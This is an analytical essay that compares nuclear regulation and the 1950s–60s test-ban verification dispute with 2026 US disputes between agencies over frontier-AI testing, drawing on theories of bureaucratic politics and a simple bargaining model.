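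Complaints about conflicting duties were one reason for the split, and the oil embargo of 1973 was another. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) devotes part of its text to justifying a separate regulator. Richard Nixon had wanted a single agency for developing all kinds of energy, and the regulators did not belong in it. He also hoped that officials who only licensed plants would do it faster. People who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted quicker licences could therefore vote for the same bill. This helps to explain why it passed, but we can infer little from it about what the bill would do.

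The evidence that separation changed regulation is mixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and rules, including the emergency cooling criteria. The change of attitude had also started before the split. In 1971 James Schlesinger, the Atomic Energy Commission's new chairman, told the industry that the agency would act as a referee and leave promotion to the companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, bitter debates over emergency cooling, quality assurance and the likelihood of a major accident occupied both agencies.

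In March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back. Regulators before and after the split had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid much less attention to small leaks and confused operators. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new agency. The regulator made many of its biggest changes, including better operator training, after the accident rather than after the split.

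Separation may still have helped. The 1974 law gave the regulator its own research office, which directly addressed the problem that the cooling dispute had exposed. Two weeks before Three Mile Island, the new agency also ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the earthquake calculations, though the old Commission might have done the same. Nobody can isolate the effect of the split, because the only comparison is between one agency before 1975 and another afterwards, and public opinion and the demand for reactors changed at the same time.

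### How far the comparison with AI holds

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most advanced AI efforts would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The same month, Altman told senators that a new American agency should license the most capable models. A few weeks later, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, rejected the comparison with nuclear governance in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023).

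The largest difference between atomic energy and frontier AI is ownership. In 1946 the Commission more or less was the nuclear industry, so it had no separate industry to regulate. Truman thought the disadvantages of a state monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own the material. Private companies own frontier models, and they would still own them even under the compulsory review bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced. A civilian AI agency created now would therefore resemble the Commission after 1954, when it depended on companies' cooperation and wanted them to succeed. This makes the 1954 law a more relevant precedent than the 1946 law that some supporters of civilian control cite.

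Limits on quantity are harder to apply to AI than to nuclear material. The Act of 1946 could forbid the Commission to give any researcher enough material for a bomb, because physicists knew roughly how much a bomb needed. AI has no quite comparable threshold. Officials can count chips, as export controls assume, and Mauricio Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that inspectors could, with enough preparation, check rules on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes. A licence for a model would therefore have to cover something that can be in many places at once, unlike a reactor licence, which covers one machine in one place.

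Congress also had a joint committee for nuclear energy, which it lacks for AI. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of either group from one party. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 2026 several committees had some jurisdiction over AI. A joint committee would make it harder to withhold information from Congress, but it would not necessarily be a sceptical overseer. Many members of the nuclear committee became enthusiasts for nuclear power, so the people best placed to notice the Commission's conflict of duties largely shared it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

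The Military Liaison Committee may be the most useful part of this history for AI. Under the 1946 Act, a civilian body made the decisions, while the armed forces had a right to information and could appeal to the president. Executive Order 14409 reversed these roles for cyber capabilities, but didn't give the Commerce Department a comparable right of appeal. People who want both kinds of agency involved, such as Tom Uren and Senator Ted Budd, could borrow the older design. They would need to be careful with its exceptions, because wording such as "from time to time" could let a president return the testing to the NSA without a vote.

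The argument for separating promotion from regulation applies to AI better than the 1946 argument does, because it doesn't depend on uranium. It is relevant to the Commerce Department, which both promotes and tests American AI. But the cooling dispute suggests that moving the testers to an independent agency would achieve little if they still relied on people with other priorities for experts, computers and access to models. In 1974 Congress gave the nuclear regulator its own laboratory budget along with its independence, whereas CAISI's budget would pay for little of the equivalent in AI.

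## The nuclear test ban: rival scientific advisers, 1954 to 1963

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors and also made and tested nuclear weapons. Until late 1957, President Eisenhower got most of his scientific advice about nuclear tests from people who wanted the tests to continue. He then acquired a second group of advisers, and for the next few years the two groups argued about how small an underground explosion a seismograph could identify. The answer mattered because the United States insisted on being able to check any ban it signed.

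### Two sets of scientists

In 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Protests against testing spread around the world. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Pentagon both opposed a ban. Their best-known scientific allies were Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two men promoted a "95% clean" hydrogen bomb. If it had worked as promised, it would have weakened the main public objection to testing.

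The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. The next month Eisenhower made James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology his science adviser and moved an existing committee of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted to explore a test ban, became its leading voice on testing. The committee had no weapons programme to protect, and Killian could write to the president directly. Early in 1959 he sent Eisenhower a technical summary for the test-ban talks and admitted in the covering note that he had not coordinated it with State, Defense or the Commission (Killian, in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*).

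The State Department stood between the two groups. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles leaned towards a ban because testing was eroding support for the United States abroad, but he had to rely on scientists outside his department to judge whether a ban could be enforced.

Early in 1958 Bethe led a working group with members from the committee, the Pentagon, the Commission and the CIA. It reported to the National Security Council that about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, backed by inspection teams and some overflights, could identify everything except some small underground tests. According to its report, the members could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage, though Richards and Zavales write that the group thought a ban carried little risk for the United States. In April the science committee, meeting on its own, decided that an inspected halt after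 that summer's tests would serve American military interests. The Commission and the Pentagon disagreed, according to a review by Dulles in Foreign Relations of the United States, the government's published record of its diplomacy.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends several kinds of wave through the earth, the fastest of which is the P-wave, which travels through rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station that records it. An earthquake pushes some rock and pulls the rest, so at least some stations should record a first movement down. A clear downward first movement at any station would rule out a bomb.

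In practice the ground is never still, so a weak P-wave often emerges gradually from the background noise, and nobody can tell which way the ground first moved. A network can therefore detect an event without identifying it, and inspectors may have to visit the site. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so catching smaller explosions means dealing with many more suspicious earthquakes and probably sending many more inspectors.

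The scientists had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. The Commission announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected it. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to about 2,300 miles, because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. The first figure had suited the Commission's case, but the Alaskan signal was also hard to distinguish from noise.

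### Geneva, 1958

Scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva that July. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* points out that the American delegation reflected the split in Washington, with an opponent of the ban (Lawrence), a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. Dulles said the delegates would need no political guidance.

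The delegations proposed networks of very different sizes. The Soviet scientists wanted 100 to 110 control posts. The American physicists Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he thought could identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a plan based on his and estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions.

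The choice between one kiloton and five was only partly technical, because it also depended on how much the Soviet Union could gain from tests too small to detect and how many foreign inspectors either country would accept. The experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. Eisenhower nevertheless offered a one-year halt to testing, and formal talks opened on 31 October.

### The threshold rises

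Just before the talks, the United States exploded several more devices underground in Nevada. The two most useful to seismologists were Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at about 19 (Barth gives 22). American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal, and that the first movement had to stand out more clearly from the noise than they had assumed. In January 1959 American diplomats told the Soviet delegation that the Geneva network would reach its 90% standard only for explosions of around 20 kilotons or more.

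Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. The figure of 3,000 was 30 times the highest estimate from Geneva.

When scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, they could not agree on what the same seismograms showed. The Soviet seismologists excluded readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where layers in the earth weaken the waves. This made the explosions look larger and easier to detect. The Americans kept those readings and estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

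Barth found that the scientists divided entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no instructions to the American scientists to emphasise technical disagreements. So the rival advisers in Washington disagreed less about the seismograms than about how much uncertainty to accept in a treaty.

### The big hole

The opponents' strongest argument came from a theory developed at RAND at Teller's suggestion. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes and cracks its surroundings, which produces strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure is low by the time it reaches the walls, so the rock springs back and the waves are far weaker. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, enough to make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton.

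Bethe and Latter presented the theory to the Soviet delegation. Bethe's support is good evidence that the physics was sound, since he wanted a ban and Latter did not. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted that the theory was valid but doubted anyone could put it into practice.

A panel that Killian appointed under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in the seismic signal more likely, depending on the rock. To improve detection, it proposed using 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the theory but suggested a reduction of less than 300-fold. The practical question was whether a government could secretly dig a cavity for a nuclear test. When the United States planned one for a shot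 of only 100 tons, officials expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

The panel reported in March 1959, but its remedies were only proposals, and evidence of how hard it was to build a cavity came later. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* recounts that opponents in Congress and the executive branch treated the Nevada data and the cavity theory as conclusive proof that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban. Opponents needed only one plausible way to cheat, while supporters had to show that every way was too difficult or too risky.

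### A ban above magnitude 4.75

Eisenhower looked for a treaty that the dispute could not block. In April 1959 he offered to ban only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, succeeded Killian that summer. By early 1960 the administration was considering a ban that would also cover the larger underground tests.

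The Pentagon wanted the right to inspect every unidentified event above magnitude 5. Keeny replied in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* that deterrence did not require checking every possible violation, since a country would need a series of secret tests to become a real threat. A group of experts that included Romney had judged the milder plan balanced, so Romney, whose numbers had done the most to damage the Geneva system, was willing to support a compromise.

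On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space as far out as anyone could detect them, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Inspectors would visit about 30% of unidentified events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union. The underground limit used magnitude instead of kilotons because the two sides could not agree on how to convert one into the other. The British called this "ingenious" in their reply, which appears in *Note From Calhoun to Goodpaster*.

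It removed the conversion between magnitude and yield from the text, but each government still needed that conversion to judge which weapons it and its rival could test. In the formulas below, from Barth and from Richards and Zavales, *m* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons.

| Whose estimate | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American delegation, 1959 | *m* = 3.65 + log *Y* | about 13 kilotons |
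| Soviet delegation, 1959 | *m* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* | about 7 kilotons |
| Romney, 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | about 19 kilotons |
| Later finding for Nevada | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 10 to 11 kilotons |
| Later finding for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kilotons |

Some of the early differences may reflect slight mismatches between the three magnitude scales then in use. The last two rows matter more because they show that the limit American officials thought would allow 19 kilotons would have allowed the United States explosions about four times as large as the Soviet Union's at their main test sites. Neither government knew this, although Soviet scientists gave a hint in March 1960 when they reported that 660 tons of TNT in Central Asia had shaken the ground as much as five kilotons would have in Nevada. Albert Latter did not accept the report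 because the Soviet scientists had supplied no details to confirm it.

The Soviet government agreed to the magnitude limit that month, provided that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. Eisenhower accepted a temporary halt that would begin only after the two sides had signed a treaty and settled the number of inspections. In May a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that was to settle these points collapsed.

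### The treaty of 1963

John F. Kennedy revived the threshold proposal in 1961, but the Soviet Union resumed testing that September and the United States soon followed. In August 1962 American and British diplomats offered Soviet leaders either a comprehensive ban with inspections or a partial ban that allowed underground tests, but they rejected both.

By then Project Vela, a research programme that grew out of the 1959 dispute, was revising the seismic estimates. It cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Other results helped the sceptics. One American test took place about 350 metres deep in New Mexican salt, but analysts estimated its depth at some 130 kilometres and would have classed it as an earthquake by the criteria under discussion.

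The negotiators also moved closer on inspections. Washington cut its demand from about 20 a year to seven, while Moscow offered two or three. After the Cuban missile crisis both leaders wanted an agreement, but on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and accepted a partial ban. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, completed the treaty in Moscow in ten days. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It does not provide for inspections, since each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory.

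Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and for that he needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They stated their terms in August, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They would support ratification with four safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
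- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

Kennedy agreed to the safeguards. They were not part of the treaty, but they committed the president to continuing the underground tests that the treaty still allowed. Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and favoured a ban, thought the Chiefs' support had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Teller still urged senators to reject the treaty, but they approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

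### Washington or Moscow?

The simplest explanation for why the treaty left out underground tests is that the Soviets refused inspections. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, and he had withdrawn even his small offer before Harriman arrived. Even if the two sides had settled on five inspections, they would still have had to agree on how inspectors would work and how many automatic recording stations each country would accept.

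But the number of inspections that Washington demanded came out of the technical dispute, and the estimates behind it were far too high. Romney had said that each year seismologists would be unable to distinguish 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, the number was approximately zero. The main improvement came from comparing P-waves with the slower waves that travel along the earth's surface, which are much larger in earthquakes than in explosions of similar P-wave strength. Seismologists worked this out only from around 1963, so the error does not show bad faith. With better estimates in 1959, though, Eisenhower might have been able to accept an inspection quota close to the Soviet one.

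Even that might not have produced a comprehensive ban, because many of its opponents wanted to continue testing whether or not they could detect Soviet tests. A 1973 statement in the Congressional Record claimed that seismologists reliably identified explosions of a few kilotons without inspections. According to the National Security Archive, senior Pentagon officials in those years still called testing a national security imperative. Verification had been a real worry in 1959, but for some opponents it was also the most acceptable reason to give publicly for a position they held on other grounds.

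Kennedy did not feel secure enough to offer five inspections, because he expected the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress to object. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty with any number of inspections acceptable to Moscow. Either Soviet resistance to inspections or American domestic opposition would therefore probably have been enough to block a comprehensive ban. Exempting underground tests removed both obstacles, since the Soviet Union could keep inspectors out and the American laboratories could keep working.

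### Less fallout, more tests

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had prompted the campaign for a ban. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

The 1963 treaty did not reduce the number of tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions. By making testing less visible, the treaty removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban, and governments made no serious attempt at one until 1977. By then, American detection methods had long met the standard Washington wanted in 1963.

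The test ban dispute resembles AI policy because both involve a threshold. When a rule applies only above a level that experts dispute, whoever does the measuring gets much of the power to decide what the rule covers. In 1959 Romney, Bethe and the Soviet seismologists could argue over the same seismograms, and later researchers could find the mistakes. But the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered frontier models with a classified test, which nobody outside the government can repeat.

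## Do disputes between agencies explain the rules?

In every case so far, officials argued and then a rule appeared, but the argument may not have caused the rule. For example, Soviet resistance to inspections could have led to the partial test ban even if Washington's scientists had agreed. Political scientists have debated for more than fifty years how much disputes inside a government explain its policies. Most of their evidence comes from foreign and military policy, so their conclusions may not fully apply to AI rules.

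### Policy as a bargain

The best-known theory comes from Allison's study of the October 1962 Cuban missile crisis, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). Allison argued that analysts were wrong to treat a government as one person choosing the best means to an end. He offered two alternatives. One explains government action through the routines of large organisations, which supply leaders with most of their information and options. The other treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different posts and unequal power. He published a revised version in 1969 and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

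The bargaining account has had the most influence on how people talk about Washington. In it, officials see different sides of a problem because they have different jobs. Allison summed this up in the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit". Officials also bring their own careers, friendships and convictions. Established channels determine who takes part and when, and the outcome may be a mixture that nobody would have chosen.

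American spy planes photographed the Soviet missiles on 14 October, ten days after a committee had decided to fly over that part of Cuba. Part of the delay came from a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force that was purely over turf, since both wanted the photographs but each wanted to run the flights. In the end, Air Force pilots flew the CIA's planes.

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies care more about autonomy than size. An agency with autonomy has a clear task and few rivals, and can do the work in its own way. It may therefore turn down new work that would bring money but also trouble. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover avoided drug enforcement, partly for fear that it would corrupt agents. The State Department's offer to give up control of mass-market encryption exports fits Wilson's argument better than the view that agencies always want more power. So does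 the 2026 fight over testing, since CAISI's budget was so small.

Terry Moe's 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* applied the bargaining idea to the design of agencies. People who want a strong regulator usually need the votes of people who don't, and those opponents ask for features that will weaken it. For example, when Congress created a workplace safety agency in 1970, it put the research in a different department and the appeals in a separate commission. Moe argued that supporters also weaken their own agency, because they expect to lose power one day and so bind it with detailed rules that their successors cannot easily change.

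In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart extended this to national security, where interest groups are weaker and departments do more of the bargaining. The military services and other departments protected their own intelligence units in 1947, so the new CIA had little authority over them. The clause against mandatory licensing in the June 2026 order is probably a recent example, because opponents of the order had reason to want the clause and supporters of the order accepted it.

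In *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, Drezner (2000) studied agencies founded to promote an idea. Such an agency is more likely to survive with its mission intact if it keeps its distance from other agencies, but it is then less likely to influence them. CAISI's officials would face this trade-off if they moved to the White House, where they might have more influence but less freedom to publish their findings.

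### The president chooses the bargainers

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that Allison had obscured the power of the president. Department heads do not bargain independently if the president appointed them, decides which of them to hear and can dismiss them. During the missile crisis, John F. Kennedy overruled his own committee's decision to attack a Cuban anti-aircraft base.

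Krasner also thought that officials often do not take the positions their jobs would predict. In 1962 the defense secretary took a much more peaceful position than the military. Two of the most important members of the committee, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were there because the president trusted them. Krasner also pointed out that engine failure and bad weather caused five of the spy flight's ten days of delay.

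He worried that the theory was bad for democracy as well as inaccurate. Voters can hardly punish a president for a policy his departments forced on him, so a theory in which departments make policy gives every president an excuse.

But Krasner conceded that agencies can make policy when the president isn't paying attention, and that Allison was more convincing about how officials carry out decisions than about how presidents reach them. Kennedy spent nearly all his time on the Cuban missile crisis and ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to the island, yet Allison found signs that the ships had stayed where they were.

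Both halves of Krasner's argument fit 2026. None of the three men who reportedly talked Trump out of signing the May order ran a department, and Trump could listen to whomever he liked. Axios reports that he also approved action on diverted chips three times in six months, which suggests that his approval did not settle the matter. Krasner might answer, correctly, that a determined president would have dismissed someone, but a president who has to follow up every instruction himself will get few of them carried out.

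Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, tried to work out when each account applies. They found that the president dominated the agenda and the main choices. Competition between agencies did more to explain how officials drafted the options, how mid-level careerists behaved and how the services fought over budgets after the war. The services' traditions strongly affected how they fought. The services also favored weapons and missions that suited those traditions over ones that would have brought them more money, which supports Wilson. The Air Force, for example, played down supporting ground troops and had still not developed a dedicated replacement for its A-10 attack aircraft twenty years later.

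If AI policy works the same way, the president would decide whether to issue an order, and the departments would have more influence over its definitions, consultation lists and thresholds. This is roughly what happened in May and June. Trump decided when there would be an order, while the NSA's role was the same in both texts. The cut from 90 days to 30 is an exception, because it was a detail that changed after the dispute had reached Trump.

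### A loose theory and a failed prediction

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complained that Allison's bargaining theory included too many factors. It covers posts, personalities, old favours, skill, misunderstandings and mistakes, so it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. The maxim that an official's post predicts his position also does not follow from the theory's assumptions. If an official takes a position that his post would not predict, it is unclear what that implies about the theory.

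Bendor and Hammond also asked why a president would bargain with subordinates when he can give them orders. They answered that a subordinate may have allies in Congress or know something the president does not. They wanted a theory built on a few specific conditions like these, which a researcher can look for.

Their most useful distinction is between disputes over goals and disputes over beliefs. Officials who want different things have to bargain, but those who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it can also try to persuade one another with evidence. David Sacks and Scott Bessent may both have wanted safe banks and a lead over China in AI. If so, much of their dispute was about whether attackers would have tools as good as Mythos within six months, and it would be clear by then which of them was right. Reporters usually describe disputes over beliefs as struggles between camps,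 and outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds of dispute apart.

Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book in 1999. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Bernstein judged that the revision left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, chose the US Navy as a case in which the theory ought to work well. Naval officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. The Navy's top officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of these communities and has great influence over what the Navy buys. If the theory is right, an aviator in the post should buy more aircraft, and a submariner more submarines.

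Rhodes compared the navy chiefs' backgrounds with procurement budgets for 1956 to 1988, shipbuilding for 1953 to 1988 and fleet changes for 1950 to 1986. A chief's background did not predict any of these in the way the theory requires. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation. But aircraft took 34.5% of the procurement budget under him and 35.5% under the three chiefs before him, a difference too small to mean anything. Rhodes found that shared ideas about how navies fight explained the fleet better than anybody's interests did.

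Zumwalt's mistake matters for the AI cases because accounts of them rely heavily on what insiders told reporters. Insiders can describe a real dispute accurately and still be wrong about whether it changed anything.

Allison's defenders can reply that the results for submariners are hard to interpret, because submariners led the Navy in those years only after the retirement of Admiral Hyman Rickover, a powerful champion of nuclear submarines. Steady budget shares could also result from a bargain in which each community left the others' money alone to protect its own. But if bargaining can explain change and the absence of change equally well, Bendor and Hammond's complaint is justified. A better answer is that posts may matter more when departments are dividing up a new subject in which none has a settled share, as they were in 2026. The Navy's communities, by contrast, had held their places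 for decades.

### A bargain over days

A simple model can make the theory more exact. Suppose two people must agree on how many days the government may have a frontier model before the developer's other partners get it. The proposer drafts the order and wants 90 days. The veto-holder wants 14 days and can only accept or refuse the draft. If he refuses, there is no order and the government gets 0 days. Each cares only about how close the result is to the number he wants.

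Refusal leaves the veto-holder 14 days from his ideal. He will therefore accept any offer *x* that is no further away than that:

|*x* − 14| ≤ 14, which means 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 28.

The proposer knows this and offers 28 days, the acceptable number closest to 90. He can get twice the 14 days the veto-holder wanted because the alternative is zero days. Trump signed an order with a maximum of 30 days, two more than the model predicts.

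The near match is much less impressive than it looks. Small changes in the assumptions produce very different predictions.

| Assumption | Predicted period |
|---|---|
| As above | 28 days |
| The veto-holder minds an extra day twice as much as a missing one | 21 days |
| Without an order, developers would still give the government 10 days | 18 days |
| The side that wants 14 days writes the text, and the other side has the veto | 14 days |
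| The veto-holder would be content with 45 days | 90 days |

Nobody outside the White House knows which row is closest to the truth. The figure of 14 was an industry request, and Trump, who held the veto, never named a number. The 90 days came from a draft that was already a compromise, so its drafters may have wanted something else. The fallback is also uncertain, because CAISI's agreements with developers would have continued without an order.

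The model also can't explain why Trump refused the May text. Its proposer never makes an offer that the veto-holder will refuse, but the text's supporters had evidently misjudged what he would accept. A more complicated model could include the proposer's uncertainty, but that would add another quantity to guess. Strictly speaking, the veto-holder in the simple version should also have rejected 30 days, which is 16 days from his ideal. The difference could be rounding, but officials could also have chosen 30 days just because they like round numbers, without any of this reasoning.

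One case could not test the model even if all the numbers were reliable. A proper test would need dozens of disputed provisions, with each side's position on record before the outcome. The model would then have to predict those outcomes better than a cruder rule, such as picking a round number somewhere between the two positions.

### Other explanations for the AI rules

Writers on AI policy often assume some version of the bargaining theory, as Görgen does in calling the May draft a compromise. To know whether bargaining shaped a rule, we have to compare it with other explanations, each of which implies something a researcher could check.

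| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining between departments | Changes in the text match objections that departments had made | The departments agreed on a text and it changed anyway |
| The president's own view | Changes begin with his instructions, and departments soon carry them out | He repeats an instruction while a department does something else |
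| Company lobbying | Changes match company requests that no department supported | The rule keeps terms that the best-connected companies opposed |
| Competition with China | Rules change after new evidence about Chinese models or chips | Rules change when that evidence has not |
| Events | Different governments respond to the same event in similar ways | Only one of them acts |

The president's view best explains why the May order was shelved, since only he could refuse to sign it. It explains less about the order he did sign, because both camps had lobbied him and he did not approve of either text until the last moment.

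The timing strongly supports lobbying as an explanation, since executives spoke to Trump just before he shelved the order and the access period then shrank. But the period was still longer than some companies had wanted, so company pressure was probably not the only influence. The companies' influence is also hard to separate from that of Sacks, who made much the same argument and had investments in the industry.

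Competition with China is the weakest of these explanations for any particular rule, though officials mention it constantly. Sacks cited it as a reason to limit testing, while Senator Ted Budd cited it as a reason to publish test results. In the chip dispute, one side used it to argue for selling chips and the other to argue against. Since all sides share the concern, it cannot explain why one side won. It may still explain why nobody in the administration publicly proposed a slow, compulsory licensing system.

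Events plainly put the subject on the agenda. Officials would hardly have tied the order to hacking ability if Mythos had not appeared in April. But Britain's testers knew about the same models and Britain produced no comparable order, so Mythos alone does not explain the American one. Events seem to determine when a government acts and which danger it has in mind, while the choice of agency and the length of a review seem to depend on which officials take part in the decision.

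The most useful records would be the successive dated drafts, the comments that departments sent to the budget office, the memo to the president on remaining disagreements, and a list of his calls. Comments are especially valuable if a department wrote them before the outcome was clear, when it had no reason to pretend it had won or had never cared.

Changes of personnel can help show whether officials' positions come from their posts or their own convictions, without waiting for the archives to open. Sean Cairncross wanted the intelligence agencies to have a larger role in testing, and Kirsten Davies now has his job. If she takes the same position, that will be some evidence that it comes with the post. If she defends CAISI's right to publish, Cairncross's own convictions probably mattered more. The test is imperfect because Trump chose Davies and may have known her views, a problem Krasner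 raised about appointments.

### Is overlap harmful?

Martin Landau argued in 1969 that it can be a mistake to resolve a dispute between agencies by giving the whole subject to one of them. A second agency can serve as a backup if the first fails, as spare systems do on an aircraft.

Bendor and Hammond use the Navy's Polaris missile to show how duplicated work can raise the chance of success. Several teams worked separately on one essential component so that at least one would finish in time. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose CAISI and the NSA each had an independent 70% chance of spotting a dangerous hacking ability. Both would miss it 9% of the time, so at least one would catch it 91% of the time.

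The gain from a second agency depends on how independent it is of the first. Two agencies that run the same tests, or rely on the same information from the developer, will tend to miss the same things, so the second adds little. The formula also covers only work that both agencies do. Freeman and Rossi avoid the word "redundancy" because agencies that share a field usually handle different parts of it. The NSA and a civilian laboratory overlap on hacking, but on biological weapons the laboratory would be doing work that the NSA does not.

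Redundancy can also block more harmless models. If two agencies can each stop a release, and each wrongly objects to 10% of harmless models, a harmless model has a 19% chance of being stopped, again assuming independence. Landau's argument therefore supports having two testers much more than giving both a veto.

Disputes between agencies can also cause delay, as they did with the spy flights over Cuba, and make it unclear who is responsible, as in the dispute over Megaspeed. Laws that require agencies to coordinate may not fix this. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that such laws can blur the lines of accountability within the executive branch and make agencies less answerable to the president.

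Freeman and Rossi still prefer coordination to merging agencies, partly because it can preserve some healthy competition between them. Besides consultation and written agreements, they recommend joint rules. In 2010 the environmental and road safety agencies wrote one for cars, so that manufacturers could meet both the greenhouse gas and the fuel economy standards with the same vehicles. Commerce and the NSA could write a testing framework together. Freeman and Rossi also want agencies to make their agreements easier to find, to have money set aside for consultation and to track the total cost of shared programmes. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) based a recommendation on their study.

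They expect the president to lead this work, since he has the strongest reason to want his departments to act consistently. Freeman had seen this done when she coordinated energy and climate policy in the Obama White House. A president who reopens agreed texts after a telephone call is harder to rely on, and consultation between departments would not have prevented the call in May.

A joint rule also needs a deadline and a fallback if the agencies miss it. In the bargaining model, changing the fallback from 0 days to 10 cut the proposer's best offer from 28 to 18. The fallback also matters when agencies write a rule together. If nothing happens until both agree, the agency that wants less testing can wait. If one agency's draft takes effect on a fixed date, the other has to object in time, as departments already must when Commerce sends them an export licence application and counts their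 silence as consent.
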